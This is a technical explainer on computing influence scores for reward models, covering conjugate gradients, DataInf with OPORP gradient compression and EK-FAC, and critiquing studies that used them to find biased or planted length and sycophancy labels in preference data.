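A pair's effect doesn't end with its own gradient step, because later steps on other pairs partly undo it. Along a direction of curvature μ, each later step of gradient descent multiplies the change by 1−ημ. If training keeps adding the pair's push at every step, the changes accumulate to

η [1 + (1−ημ) + (1−ημ)² + …] = 1/μ

TracIn counts only the initial change at each visit. The influence function counts the accumulated change, which is why it divides by the curvature.

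To do this in all directions at once, one solves the linear system

(H + λI) x = ∇Q

and gives training pair k the score (1−pₖ) x·Δgₖ. The solution is also the lowest point of the quadratic function ½xᵀ(H + λI)x − ∇Q·x, provided that H + λI has only positive curvature. Conjugate gradients searches for this point without forming H. Martens, in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, applied this approach to the training of deep networks.

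The search starts at x = 0, with both the residual r and the search direction d equal to ∇Q. It then repeats four operations:

1. Compute h = (H + λI)d.
2. Set α = (r·r)/(d·h) and add αd to x.
3. Subtract αh from r, which leaves the part of ∇Q that x doesn't yet account for.
4. Set the next direction to the new r plus β times the old d, where β is the new value of r·r divided by the old one.

The choice of β makes each direction conjugate to all the earlier ones, meaning that dᵢᵀ(H + λI)dⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j. A new step therefore doesn't undo the minimization along earlier directions.

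The earlier example with three weights and two training pairs shows how the correction builds up. After one step, the pairs' scores are 2 and 0, which are the gradient similarities times a constant because x is still a multiple of ∇Q. After two steps, the scores are 1.6 and −0.8, so the indirect effect of the second pair now appears but is too large. After three steps, they are 1.5 and −0.5, the exact answer. In general, according to *A Distributed Optimisation Framework Combining Natural Gradient with Hessian-Free* (2021), the method takes as many steps as the matrix has distinct eigenvalues or clusters of eigenvalues. Larger damping reduces the number of steps because it makes the curvatures more alike.

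Backpropagating twice gives the product Hd. The model scores both responses to a prompt, and one backward pass from the loss gives ∇ℓ. The dot product ∇ℓ·d is a single number, and a second backward pass from it gives ∇²ℓ d. Both responses must stay in memory as parts of one calculation, because p depends on both rewards and the second pass must account for how p changes. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, the product is p(1−p)(Δg·d)Δg.

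Each such product takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and a step on the full training set needs one product for every pair. Implementations usually stop once r is short enough or after a fixed number of steps. Each query needs its own solve, but if only the average score over a query set matters, one solve with the average query gradient is enough, because x depends linearly on ∇Q.

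### Negative curvature and changing batches

Conjugate gradients can fail badly if the Hessian has negative curvature. The small LoRA example from earlier has the Hessian [0.25 −0.5; −0.5 0]. With damping of λ = 0.01 and a query gradient of (0, 1), the curvature along the first search direction is only 0.01, so the first step leads to x = (0, 100). The second step leads to (−2.0, −1.1), which solves the system but is a saddle point of the quadratic objective, not a minimum. Stopping after one step would have given the second weight the wrong sign and made it about a hundred times too large.

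*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) reports that negative eigenvalues occur in practice and are not necessarily small. Enough damping would remove the problem, but *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) notes that the amount required can distort the scores. Using the Gauss-Newton matrix avoids the problem. A solver can also check the sign of d·h at every step, since a negative value proves negative curvature.

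The guarantees also require the matrix to stay the same throughout the solve. If each step uses the Hessian of a new mini-batch, the directions are not conjugate with respect to any one matrix, and r no longer measures the error in x.

Suppose that one training pair in 20 contributes a curvature of 4 along some direction and the others contribute nothing. The average curvature is 0.2, so with damping λ = 0.01, the correct solution for a query gradient of 1 along this direction is 1/0.21 = 4.8. A random batch of 20 pairs contains no such pair 36% of the time. Only the damping term then remains, so the solver takes a step of 1/0.01 = 100. It subtracts αh = 1 from the residual, gets zero and stops. The answer is 21 times too large, but the error doesn't show up in the residual.

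Experiments in *The error accumulation in the conjugate gradient method for degenerate problem* (Ryabtsev, 2020) suggest that noise is not always this harmful. Ryabtsev added noise to the matrix of a quadratic problem and found that errors did not build up from step to step. But in the example above, one wrong step is enough to cause the harm, and a batch of 20 pairs can miss a direction altogether.

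Using the same batch for the whole solve restores the guarantees, but only for that batch's Hessian. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (Tatzel, Mucsányi et al., 2024) studied an image classifier with batches of 512. Along a batch's steepest directions, the batch had about ten times the curvature of the full dataset. Most conjugate-gradient directions sloped downhill on the batch but uphill on the full data. *Block-diagonal Hessian-free Optimization for Training Neural Networks* (2017) recommends stopping early to avoid such overfitting. For influence scores, stopping early keeps the result close to gradient similarity.

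Koh and Liang describe an alternative that can use a fresh sample at every step. It starts from x = ∇Q and repeatedly replaces x with ∇Q + (I − Hⱼ)x, where Hⱼ is the Hessian of a random training example, scaled so that its curvature is at most 1. Sampling errors average out because this update, unlike the formula for α, has no Hessian in a denominator. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of digits, ten runs of 5,000 steps gave accurate influence estimates. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

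### Pruning a set of summary comparisons

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared conjugate gradients with gradient similarity on a reward model. They used OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and kept only the roughly 8,500 pairs in which at least one summary had 24 tokens or fewer. To save computation, they also removed the posts that the summaries described. The model could therefore learn about the summaries' length and style but not their accuracy.

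They trained LoRA adapters on Llama-3.2-1B for three epochs with AdamW. They then ran conjugate gradients separately for each of 100 query pairs, with λ = 0.01 and a fresh batch of 20 training pairs at every step. They averaged each training pair's scores over the queries, removed the pairs with the most harmful or most helpful scores, retrained from the original checkpoint and measured accuracy on 1,000 test pairs. For comparison, they also removed pairs at random or by gradient similarity.

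Removing the most harmful pairs did little to improve accuracy. Removing 10% by influence score gave the best result, 1.5 percentage points above training on the full dataset. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias say this gain was not statistically significant, and the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs is about 1.5 points. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as the full dataset. Removing pairs by gradient similarity did about as well as removing them at random.

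Removing the most helpful pairs had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell to chance after removing the top 30% by gradient similarity, but only to about 56% after removing the top 30% by influence score. The six-point gap is hard to explain by the sampling of test pairs alone, but it could partly reflect variation between training runs.

### Curvature or a noisy solver

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tentatively attribute their results to curvature. They suggest that helpful pairs lie in flat regions, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity matrix and both methods work, while harmful pairs contradict the rest of the data and lie in steep regions, where gradient similarity fails.

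If this were right, the two rankings should agree about helpful pairs and disagree about harmful ones. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found the opposite. The rankings agreed strongly about the most harmful pairs, but little more than chance about the most helpful. Both methods therefore removed many of the same harmful pairs, so the small difference in accuracy there is probably noise.

A faulty solver is a more likely explanation. Batches of 20 can produce steps that are far too long, and averaging over 100 queries removes random errors but not a bias towards long steps. The Hessian probably also had negative curvature. With a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and about 200 training steps, AdamW would have moved each adapter weight by only about 0.001. If the adapters started with B = 0, as is usual, they were still very close to their starting point, where the Hessian has negative curvature, as in the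 small LoRA example. Damping of 0.01 fixes this only if the Hessian has no eigenvalue at or below −0.01.

Noise could also explain why agreement was worse for helpful pairs. Suppose the model mainly learned one habit, such as preferring longer summaries, and 65% of the training pairs supported it. A fitted model has an error of 0.65 on a dissenting pair and 0.35 on a supporting one, so the harmful pairs have larger gradients and are easier to distinguish from the noise.

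The same assumption shows how gradient similarity could reduce accuracy to chance. Removing 30 supporting pairs out of every 100 leaves 35 for the habit and 35 against it, so the model has no net preference about the habit to learn. Correct influence scores might not rank those 30 pairs highest. Many pairs teach the habit, so the curvature along it is high and each of them matters little, while pairs that teach something rarer rank higher. Curvature could therefore have caused the accuracy gap even with a perfect solver, though not for the reason Fein and Aranguiz-Dias give.

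Solving the linear system exactly, using dot products between the pairs' gradients, would distinguish these explanations. For 8,500 pairs and 1.2 million adapter weights, the gradients take up 41 gigabytes, but the matrix of their dot products takes up only 0.3. If the exact scores agreed with gradient similarity about the most helpful pairs, the disagreement came from the solver; otherwise, it came from the curvature correction. A simpler check is to run conjugate gradients twice with different random batches and see whether the two rankings match.

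Better solves would also have been feasible. With 100 queries and batches of 20, taking one step for every query used 2,000 Hessian-vector products. A single solve for the average query gradient, with all 8,500 pairs in each step, would have used about four times as many per step and had no sampling noise.

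## DataInf with compressed gradients

The conjugate gradient method needs many Hessian-vector products, and with small batches its answer can be worse than no correction. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this step-by-step search by approximating the inverse Hessian with a short formula that uses only dot products between gradients. Min and colleagues combined the formula with gradient compression and used it to look for biased labels in the training data of reward models.

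### The approximation

Write gᵢ for the loss gradient of training pair i, which is −(1−pᵢ)Δgᵢ. DataInf uses the empirical Fisher, the average of the outer products gᵢgᵢᵀ, in place of the Hessian. With damping, the matrix to invert is

F + λI = (1/n) Σ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)

Each term of the sum is easy to invert. It has curvature λ + ‖gᵢ‖² in the direction of gᵢ and λ in every perpendicular direction, and the Sherman-Morrison formula, which is the Woodbury identity for a single vector, gives

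(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [ I − gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²) ]

DataInf inverts the n terms separately and averages the results. This swaps the order of two operations that don't commute. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, but the average of their inverses is 0.67. With the swap, the influence score becomes

score of k = ((1−pₖ)/λ) [ ∇Q·Δgₖ − (1/n) Σ (∇Q·gᵢ)(gᵢ·Δgₖ) / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²) ]

The first term in the brackets is gradient similarity. The sum corrects for curvature by subtracting the part of the similarity that lies in directions other training pairs share.

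The calculation takes two passes over the training pairs. The first pass computes the length of each pair's gradient and its dot product with the query gradient, then uses these values to build a corrected query vector. The second pass takes the dot product of that vector with each training gradient. The work grows linearly with n, the number of training pairs, whereas the exact solve needs the dot product of every two training gradients.

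Kwon and colleagues apply the formula to each layer separately and add up the results, which ignores curvature that links different layers. They set a layer's λ to a tenth of the average squared entry of its gradients. This is tiny compared with a gradient's squared length, which is the sum of the squared entries across all the layer's weights. In a layer with 65,536 adapter weights, a pair's gradient would have to be about 800 times shorter than usual for its part of the correction to halve.

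When λ is negligible, a comparison's error 1−pᵢ cancels from gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²), and only the direction of Δgᵢ remains. This is useful because badly fitted pairs, which dominate the empirical Fisher, count no more than other pairs in DataInf's correction. But the correction also gives a pair with a margin of 5 the same weight as a pair with a margin of 0, although the first contributes far less curvature to the true loss.

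### When the swap is harmless

If all the training gradients are identical up to sign, the n terms are identical too, and averaging their inverses gives the right answer. The gradients' lengths have to match as well as their directions. For two parallel gradients with lengths 1 and 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the true inverse along their direction is 1.9, but DataInf gives 25.5 because the short gradient's large inverse dominates the average.

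DataInf reduces the inverse too little when the gradients point in different directions. For example, with 100 mutually perpendicular training gradients of length 1 and λ = 0.01, the average curvature along each gradient is 1/100, so the true inverse along it is 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50. DataInf averages 100 inverses, only one of which includes any curvature in that direction. That one equals 1/1.01 = 0.99 and the other 99 equal 1/0.01 = 100, so the average is about 99. The inverse would be 100 with no curvature correction, so DataInf reduces it by about 1% when it should reduce it by half.

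The ranking stays correct in this example because the error is the same in every direction, but it may not if some directions are more common than others. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 pairs share one gradient of length 1, perhaps because they all teach the model to prefer longer answers, while the other 500 have gradients perpendicular to it and to one another. With λ = 0.001, the true inverse is 2 along the common direction and 500 along each rare one. Agreement with the query along a rare direction should therefore count 250 times as much as agreement along the common one. DataInf's values are 999 and 500, so it counts only about twice as much.

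These numbers reflect a general limit on DataInf. It multiplies the query gradient by 1/λ and then subtracts a fraction of the result in each direction. Over any set of perpendicular directions, these fractions sum to less than 1, because each of the n pairs contributes less than 1/n. DataInf can therefore subtract more than half in at most one direction per layer. The true inverse subtracts a fraction μ/(μ + λ) in a direction of curvature μ, which can be close to 1 in hundreds of directions at once.

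DataInf's scores are exactly proportional to those from the true inverse if the training gradients have equal lengths and span only two dimensions. This holds in the earlier example with three weights and two training pairs, where the exact scores were 1.5 and −0.5 and DataInf gives 2.4 and −0.8. I therefore expect the method to work best when one pattern dominates the training data and the query is about something else. This may be the case for a reward model that mostly learns to prefer long answers.

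### The error bound and the original tests

Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a layer with d weights, the difference between DataInf's matrix and the true inverse has a spectral norm of at most order d² if the gradient entries and λ stay bounded. They conclude that DataInf suits LoRA, where each layer has few trainable weights, though they say the bound may be pessimistic.

The bound is very pessimistic. In the example with 100 perpendicular gradients, the steps of the proof give a bound of 32 million, but the actual error is 49. No error can exceed 1/λ = 100, because both matrices have all their eigenvalues between 0 and 1/λ. The error depends on how varied the gradients are, not on the number of weights, d. Adding weights for which every training gradient is zero would increase d without changing any score. However, a larger adapter probably makes the gradients more varied.

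To measure the error, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, on four text classification datasets. They put LoRA adapters on the value matrices of the attention layers and flipped 20% of the training labels. They compared DataInf's scores with those from an exact inverse of the same damped, layer-by-layer empirical Fisher. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, the correlation with rank-1 adapters was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for gradient similarity and 0.45 for LiSSA. Koh and Liang had run LiSSA, an iterative method, for thousands of steps, but Kwon and colleagues ran it for 10.

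The correlation generally fell as the adapter rank rose from 1 to 4. Reward models often have adapters of higher rank, such as the 16 that Min and colleagues used, so 0.64 is a generous estimate of how well DataInf would reproduce exact scores for them. This correlation measures agreement with a particular matrix, not with the results of retraining.

In the same experiments, DataInf found the flipped labels better than gradient similarity and LiSSA did, as measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random mislabelled example scores higher than a random correct one. DataInf did about as well as the exact scores and sometimes better. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the choice of damping may have made the exact scores worse, or that correct but ambiguous examples also have a large influence. It may also be that the empirical Fisher lowers the exact scores of badly fitted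 examples, while the size of the errors has little effect on DataInf's scores.

DataInf took 13 seconds to score 4,500 examples from one dataset, compared with 70 seconds for LiSSA and 11,279 seconds for the exact inverse. The exact method was this slow because it inverted matrices with one row per weight. An exact solve from dot products between gradients would have needed a matrix with only 4,500 rows.

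DataInf's largest gains over gradient similarity came from a test with Llama-2-13B-chat, Meta's language model with 13 billion weights. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned it on 900 arithmetic word problems of ten kinds, then checked whether the training examples with the most helpful scores for a test problem were of the same kind as that problem. Under DataInf, 99.9% of the 90 most helpful examples were, compared with 26% under gradient similarity. The gain was smaller on a set of sentence transformations, such as reversing the order of the words, because gradient similarity already reached 98.5%.

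A direction shared by the gradients would explain this pattern. Word problems all have a similar format, which can dominate the dot product of any two gradients, and DataInf can remove one such direction in each layer. But DataInf also divides each layer's contribution by that layer's λ, which puts the layers on a similar scale, while the baseline adds up the raw dot products. This rescaling alone might have produced part of the gain.

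Doing well on the test also depends more on recognising a template than on finding the examples that changed the model. After fine-tuning, the model solved only 20% of the problems when it had to answer directly, yet the scores separated the ten kinds of problem almost perfectly.

### Compressing the gradients

The second pass is a nuisance for a large reward model. The adapter gradients of Llama-3-8B take up 160 megabytes per comparison, too much to keep for a large dataset, so one has to compute every gradient twice. Min and colleagues avoid this by storing a short version of each gradient that roughly preserves dot products. They use a method that Ping Li and Xiaoyun Li introduced in *OPORP* (2023), whose name stands for "one permutation + one random projection". It has three steps:

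1. Shuffle the 42 million entries of the gradient into a random order.
2. Multiply each entry by +1 or −1, chosen at random.
3. Cut the list into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries each, and replace each bin with the sum of its entries.

Every gradient gets the same shuffle and the same signs. The dot product of two compressed gradients therefore equals the true dot product plus the products of different entries that landed in the same bin. The signs of these extra products are random, so they cancel on average.

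For example, suppose the gradients are (1, 2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 0), whose dot product is 4, and the shuffle puts the first and third entries in one bin and the second and fourth in the other. Each bin then adds one unwanted product of size 1, with a random sign. The compressed dot product is 2, 4 or 6 depending on the signs, and 4 on average.

The typical error follows the same rule as for TRAK's random projection. With 65,536 bins, it is about 0.4% of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or about 0.55% if the gradients are parallel.

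The compression itself requires little computation. Compressing a gradient takes 42 million sign changes and additions, whereas multiplying it by a dense random matrix of the same output size would take 2.7 trillion multiplications. The method also stores only two lists of random numbers, the order and the signs. *OPORP* notes that storing them is often practical even for vectors with a billion entries.

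A compressed gradient takes up 256 kilobytes, 640 times less than the original. Min and colleagues put the storage for 100,000 comparisons at 24.4 gigabytes instead of 15.6 terabytes. With a dataset of that size and 1,000 query pairs, their method took 11.1 hours, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. Nearly all of the 11.1 hours went into computing and compressing the gradients, and the scores took 92 seconds. The advantage grows with the number of queries, because a new query set needs its own gradients and another minute or two for scoring, but no further pass over the training data.

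Besides adding random error, compressing the whole gradient as a single vector mixes weights from different layers in the same bin, so the layers can no longer have separate corrections or values of λ. DataInf can then shrink the query gradient by more than half along only one direction for the entire network, instead of one direction per layer. Compressing each layer separately would avoid this.

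Min and colleagues compared DataInf with and without gradient compression in their experiments on biased labels. For length bias, the AUC for detecting planted labels was 0.800 with compression and 0.794 without it. For sycophancy, it was 0.711 with compression and 0.715 without it. They report a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions' scores for sycophancy. For length bias, their table lists a correlation of 0.94 beside one method and 0.54 beside the other, although the correlation between two sets of scores can have only one value.

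A correlation of 0.94 is much easier to believe than 0.54. Random errors large enough to reduce the correlation to 0.54 would also have blurred the difference between planted and other labels. Assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, the AUC should then have dropped from 0.794 to about 0.67, but it didn't drop. A few extreme scores could lower this kind of correlation without affecting the AUC, so 0.54 is possible, but a value near 0.94 also fits the result for sycophancy and the close agreement that Kachler and colleagues found with gradients compressed to the same size.

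Compression also removes much of the reason for using DataInf. With compressed gradients, the exact solve for 15,000 pairs, including the matrix of dot products, takes well under a second on the kind of processor assumed earlier, which is negligible compared with the time for backpropagation. The exact solve can also use the Gauss-Newton weights p(1−p) instead of the empirical Fisher.

The exact solve is more sensitive to compression errors, though. Errors of 0.4% in 225 million dot products can add up to about the squared length of a typical gradient, which would distort the directions of low curvature. The exact solve would need either enough damping to outweigh these errors or more bins.

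### Finding planted biases

To test whether influence scores can find biased labels, Min and colleagues planted some in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, using 15,000 comparisons for each experiment. For length bias, they chose 20% of the pairs and made the longer response the winner, which reversed 6.56% of all labels in the dataset. For sycophancy, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each response from 1 to 5 for flattery and agreement with the user, then reversed 4.17% of the labels so that the more sycophantic response won. In a check of 100 responses, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.56, and two researchers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62.

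They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each dataset for four epochs. The query set for length bias contained 2,629 held-out pairs in which the shorter response had won, and the one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response had won. They treated a high influence score, which means that the pair harms the model on the query set, as a sign of a planted label. The table gives the AUC for this detector and four others.

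| Detector | Length bias | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |

The last two detectors look for pairs that are unusual compared with the rest of the data. Shared biases aren't unusual, so it makes sense that these detectors did little better than chance.

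With an AUC of 0.8, anyone checking the labels by hand would still have to read many pairs. At the threshold that caught 80% of the planted length labels, the detector also flagged a third of the other pairs. A checker would have to read about 5,500 pairs to find 787 planted labels, compared with 12,000 if they read the pairs in random order. For sycophancy, they would have to read about 7,800 pairs to find 500 planted labels.

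The comparison favours influence scores because only they had information about which bias to look for, supplied by the concise query set. A far simpler rule could have used the same information by flagging every pair in which the longer response won. It would catch all the planted length labels, since each one makes the longer response win. Going by the share of labels that Min and colleagues had to reverse, this rule would have an AUC of about 0.64, slightly better than the model's confidence. Influence scores did much better, so they must also reflect how strongly a pair pushes the model or how badly it fits with the other labels.

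DataInf was also not compared with gradient similarity, so we can't tell from the results whether its curvature correction contributed anything. Since the correction is so limited when the gradients are varied, the plain dot product might have found nearly as many planted labels.

Min and colleagues compared influence scores with language models as judges. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three examples and asked them which response was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, influence scores caught 5.3% more of the planted length-biased labels than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy, the differences were 14.8% and 11.9%. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help. Both models date from 2024, and a current one would probably do better, especially if the prompt described the bias.

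### Biases already in the data

Because planted labels are artificial, Min and colleagues repeated the scoring with the original labels, which produced the 100 pairs described earlier. Four human checkers judged 47 of these pairs mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random sample. In the same check for sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. The checkers saw the responses in random order and without the original labels, though two of them co-wrote the study.

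The result for length is more impressive than the one for sycophancy. For length, the share of wrong labels was 3.6 times that in the random sample, and the checkers were asked to pick the more helpful and honest response, not the shorter one. For sycophancy, the ratio was only 1.7. There, the checkers disagreed with a third of the labels even in the random sample, which suggests that many of those pairs were hard to judge.

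In the experiment with planted labels, the method gave one of the most harmful scores for sycophancy to a pair in which the user thanks the assistant for analysing a story. The chosen response offers sympathy for the user's unhappy experience and advice about romantic relationships, while the rejected one reads "You're welcome!"

### How the query set changes the result

The choice of query set affected the scores more than anything else Min and colleagues varied. When they replaced the concise set with 3,492 held-out pairs in which the longer response had won, the AUC for planted length labels fell from 0.800 to 0.202. An AUC of 0.202 is as informative as one of 0.798, but the ranking is reversed, so the second query set gave the planted labels the most helpful scores.

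The formula predicts this if length is the main thing the pairs in each query set share. Differences in content vary from pair to pair and largely cancel in the average gradient, while the difference in length always has the same sign. Both query sets consisted of real human preferences, so correct labels alone don't make a query set suitable. With all the held-out pairs as the query set, the scores could still detect the planted labels, but less well than with the concise set.

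The query set can be small, but it has to resemble the training data. Detection stopped improving at about 50 query pairs for length bias and about 100 for sycophancy. Min and colleagues also tried 145 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response was the more helpful one. With these, the AUC for length bias was only 0.620, practically the same as for the model's confidence, which needs no query set. Too few pairs can't be the reason, because 50 pairs from HH-RLHF were enough.

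They attribute the drop to differences between the datasets. HelpSteer2 contains prompts from real ChatGPT users, ranging from single keywords to long instructions, and responses from a newer model, while HH-RLHF mostly contains simple questions. The gradient for "shorter is better" evidently depends on the kind of text. Someone who wants to check a dataset for a bias should therefore collect a few dozen trusted labels on pairs from that dataset instead of using an existing benchmark.

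A query set can also represent an expert's judgement. Min and colleagues simulated two labellers, Alice and Bob, who used the same HelpSteer2 ratings of each response's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weighted them differently. Alice, the expert, put most weight on correctness and counted verbosity against a response. Across five alternative sets of weights, Bob agreed with Alice on an average of 73% of the 8,218 training pairs.

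The researchers trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed influence scores with Alice's 432 labelled pairs as the query set. They used the scores to split Bob's pairs into a more harmful half and a more helpful half, then trained a linear classifier to tell the halves apart from the four ratings. The classifier's weights became Bob's new weights for those ratings. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points, and 50 query pairs gave almost the same result as 400. Splitting the pairs by Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours instead made his agreement worse.

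The reward model's accuracy on Alice's labels rose less, by 2.2 points. The simulation also assumes that an expert and a novice would give every response the same four ratings, and Min and colleagues say that real labellers might not. If Bob can't tell which answer is correct, learning to put more weight on correctness won't help him much.

### Reversing the flagged labels

Detecting planted labels is useful only if acting on the scores improves the reward model. Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the most harmful scores in the datasets with planted bias, retrained, and measured accuracy separately on the held-out pairs that the shorter and the longer response had won. The results for length bias were:

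| Training labels | Accuracy where the shorter response won | Accuracy where the longer response won |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 3.28% of labels reversed | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| 6.56% of labels reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% of labels reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original labels, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Accuracy on the concise set rose by 14.2 points, surpassing that of the model trained on the original labels. But this query set was also used to choose which labels to reverse, and accuracy on the other set fell by 6.9 points. Min and colleagues suggest that reversing extra labels also removed biases already in the original data. The human check gives this some support, but it is at least as likely that the reversals went too far and taught the model to prefer short answers, since its accuracy on pairs where the longer response won ended up 3.8 points below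 that of the model trained on the original labels.

The detector's precision supports the same conclusion. Averaged over thresholds, only 24% of the pairs it flagged for length bias had planted labels, so most of the reversed labels were probably original ones. Many of those would have been correct by the human checkers' standard.

A more basic problem is that the accuracies for length are too low. The overall accuracy, weighted by the sizes of the two sets, was 47.1% with the planted bias, 49.3% after the largest number of reversals and 49.0% with the original labels. Guessing would give 50%, and a reward model trained on 15,000 human comparisons should do better. There may be a mistake in the evaluation or in the table, so the changes in accuracy are hard to interpret until someone repeats the experiment.

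The sycophancy results look more normal. Reversing 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where the less sycophantic response was preferred, and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on pairs where the more sycophantic one was preferred. Across both sets, correct predictions rose from 206 to 225 out of 321. The model trained on the original labels got 218 right, and that difference of seven could easily be chance.

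## EK-FAC for a scalar reward and two responses

DataInf can correct strongly for only one direction per layer, and the exact solve needs a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of pairs. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) avoids both limits. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced it to train neural networks faster. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each layer with two fairly small matrices, whose sizes depend on the layer and not on the amount of data. A later version, EK-FAC, also corrects the eigenvalues of this approximation.

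No published study seems to compute EK-FAC influence scores for a Bradley-Terry reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used conjugate gradients, and Min and colleagues used DataInf. Laplace-LoRA does use two matrices per layer, but to estimate uncertainty rather than influence. The adaptation to pairs described here therefore follows from the formulas, and nobody has tested it.

### K-FAC for one linear layer

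A linear layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W to get the output s = Wa. Backpropagation then computes the backward signal g, a vector that is the derivative of the loss with respect to s. If the layer processes one input per training example, the gradient for W is the outer product gaᵀ, so the weight from input i to output k has the gradient gₖaᵢ.

The curvature that links two weights is the average product of their gradients. For the weight from i to k and the weight from j to l, this is the average of aᵢaⱼgₖgₗ over the training examples. K-FAC replaces it with a product of two averages:

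average(aᵢaⱼgₖgₗ) ≈ average(aᵢaⱼ) × average(gₖgₗ)

Let C be the average of aaᵀ over the layer's inputs a, and let S be the average of ggᵀ over its backward signals g. Both are loosely called covariances, although neither subtracts the mean. The approximation needs only these two matrices. It replaces the layer's full curvature matrix with their Kronecker product, C ⊗ S, which contains every entry of C multiplied by every entry of S. This is exact if the inputs are statistically independent of the backward signals. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while C and S have 16.8 million each.

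The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so if V is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged in the shape of W, the corrected gradient is S⁻¹VC⁻¹. For the layer above, this takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ multiplications, or about a millisecond on the processor assumed earlier. K-FAC ignores curvature between layers, so one can correct each layer separately and add the scores.

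### Refitting the eigenvalues

The eigenvectors of C and S define a set of perpendicular directions for the layer's weights, the Kronecker eigenbasis. K-FAC's curvature along each direction is an eigenvalue of C times an eigenvalue of S. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, kept these directions but measured the curvature along each one directly. With U_C and U_S for the two matrices of eigenvectors and G for an example's gradient, the new eigenvalues are

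Λₖᵢ = average of [(U_Sᵀ G U_C)ₖᵢ]²

Suppose half of the training examples have input (2, 0) and signal (2, 0), and the other half have input (0, 1) and signal (0, 1). The first half only ever changes the weight from input 1 to output 1, with a gradient of 4, and the second half only the weight from input 2 to output 2, with a gradient of 1. The true curvatures of the four weights are therefore

[8 0; 0 0.5]

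Both C and S have 2 and 0.5 on the diagonal, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as [4 1; 1 0.25]. This is half the true curvature for the two weights that the examples use, and it is nonzero for the other two, whose true curvature is zero. EK-FAC's refitted eigenvalues are exactly right.

To apply the damped inverse, one rotates V into the eigenbasis, divides each entry by the corresponding entry of Λ + λ, and rotates the result back. This takes twice as many multiplications as K-FAC's inverse. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue.

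George and colleagues prove that no other eigenvalues in this basis bring the approximation closer to the true matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries. They also point out that a closer matrix doesn't guarantee a more accurate result after inversion. EK-FAC still can't represent curvature that links two directions of the basis.

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores M² + P² + MP numbers. For the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B, that comes to about 126 gigabytes, compared with 480 terabytes for the full gradients of 15,000 pairs. EK-FAC is much less useful for LoRA. Each of the two thin matrices is a separate linear layer with one side as wide as the original matrix, so at rank 16 EK-FAC stores about 99 gigabytes for only 42 million adapter weights. The exact solve needs only 0.9 gigabytes for its matrix of 15,000 pairs. EK-FAC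 is therefore mainly useful for fully trained networks and very large datasets.

### One preference instead of many tokens

The signals in S should be computed from labels sampled from the model's own predictions, because using the recorded labels would approximate the empirical Fisher instead of the true Fisher. For a language model, this means sampling a token at every position. A reward model predicts only which response wins, so one samples a single preference per pair, choosing the recorded winner with probability p.

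For each response, let b be the derivative of its reward with respect to the layer's output. If the draw agrees with the label, the signals are −(1−p)b for the chosen response and (1−p)b for the rejected one. If it disagrees, they are pb and −pb. Both responses have to share one draw. The factors −(1−p) and p average to zero over many draws, so with separate draws, every product of the two responses' signals would also average to zero, and what the responses have in common would no longer cancel.

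As with the full Gauss-Newton matrix, the draw isn't necessary, because one can backpropagate the margin and multiply the signals by √(p(1−p)). The software library curvlinops has an equivalent option that takes one backward pass per model output. This would be impractical for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but a pair needs only one pass because it has only one margin.

### Positions and the shared prompt

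A language model applies each layer at every token position, so a pair's gradient is a sum of many outer products. For the margin it is

Δ_W = Σ b⁺ₜ(a⁺ₜ)ᵀ − Σ b⁻ₜ(a⁻ₜ)ᵀ

where the first sum runs over the prompt and the chosen response, and the second over the prompt and the rejected response.

The prompt appears in both sums. In a standard language model, a token can't depend on later tokens, so with dropout switched off, the layer's inputs at the prompt positions are identical in both passes. The backward signals differ because they come from different responses. A prompt position with input a therefore contributes (b⁺ − b⁻)aᵀ, and one can subtract the signals first. This shortcut doesn't work for the response positions, because their inputs differ.

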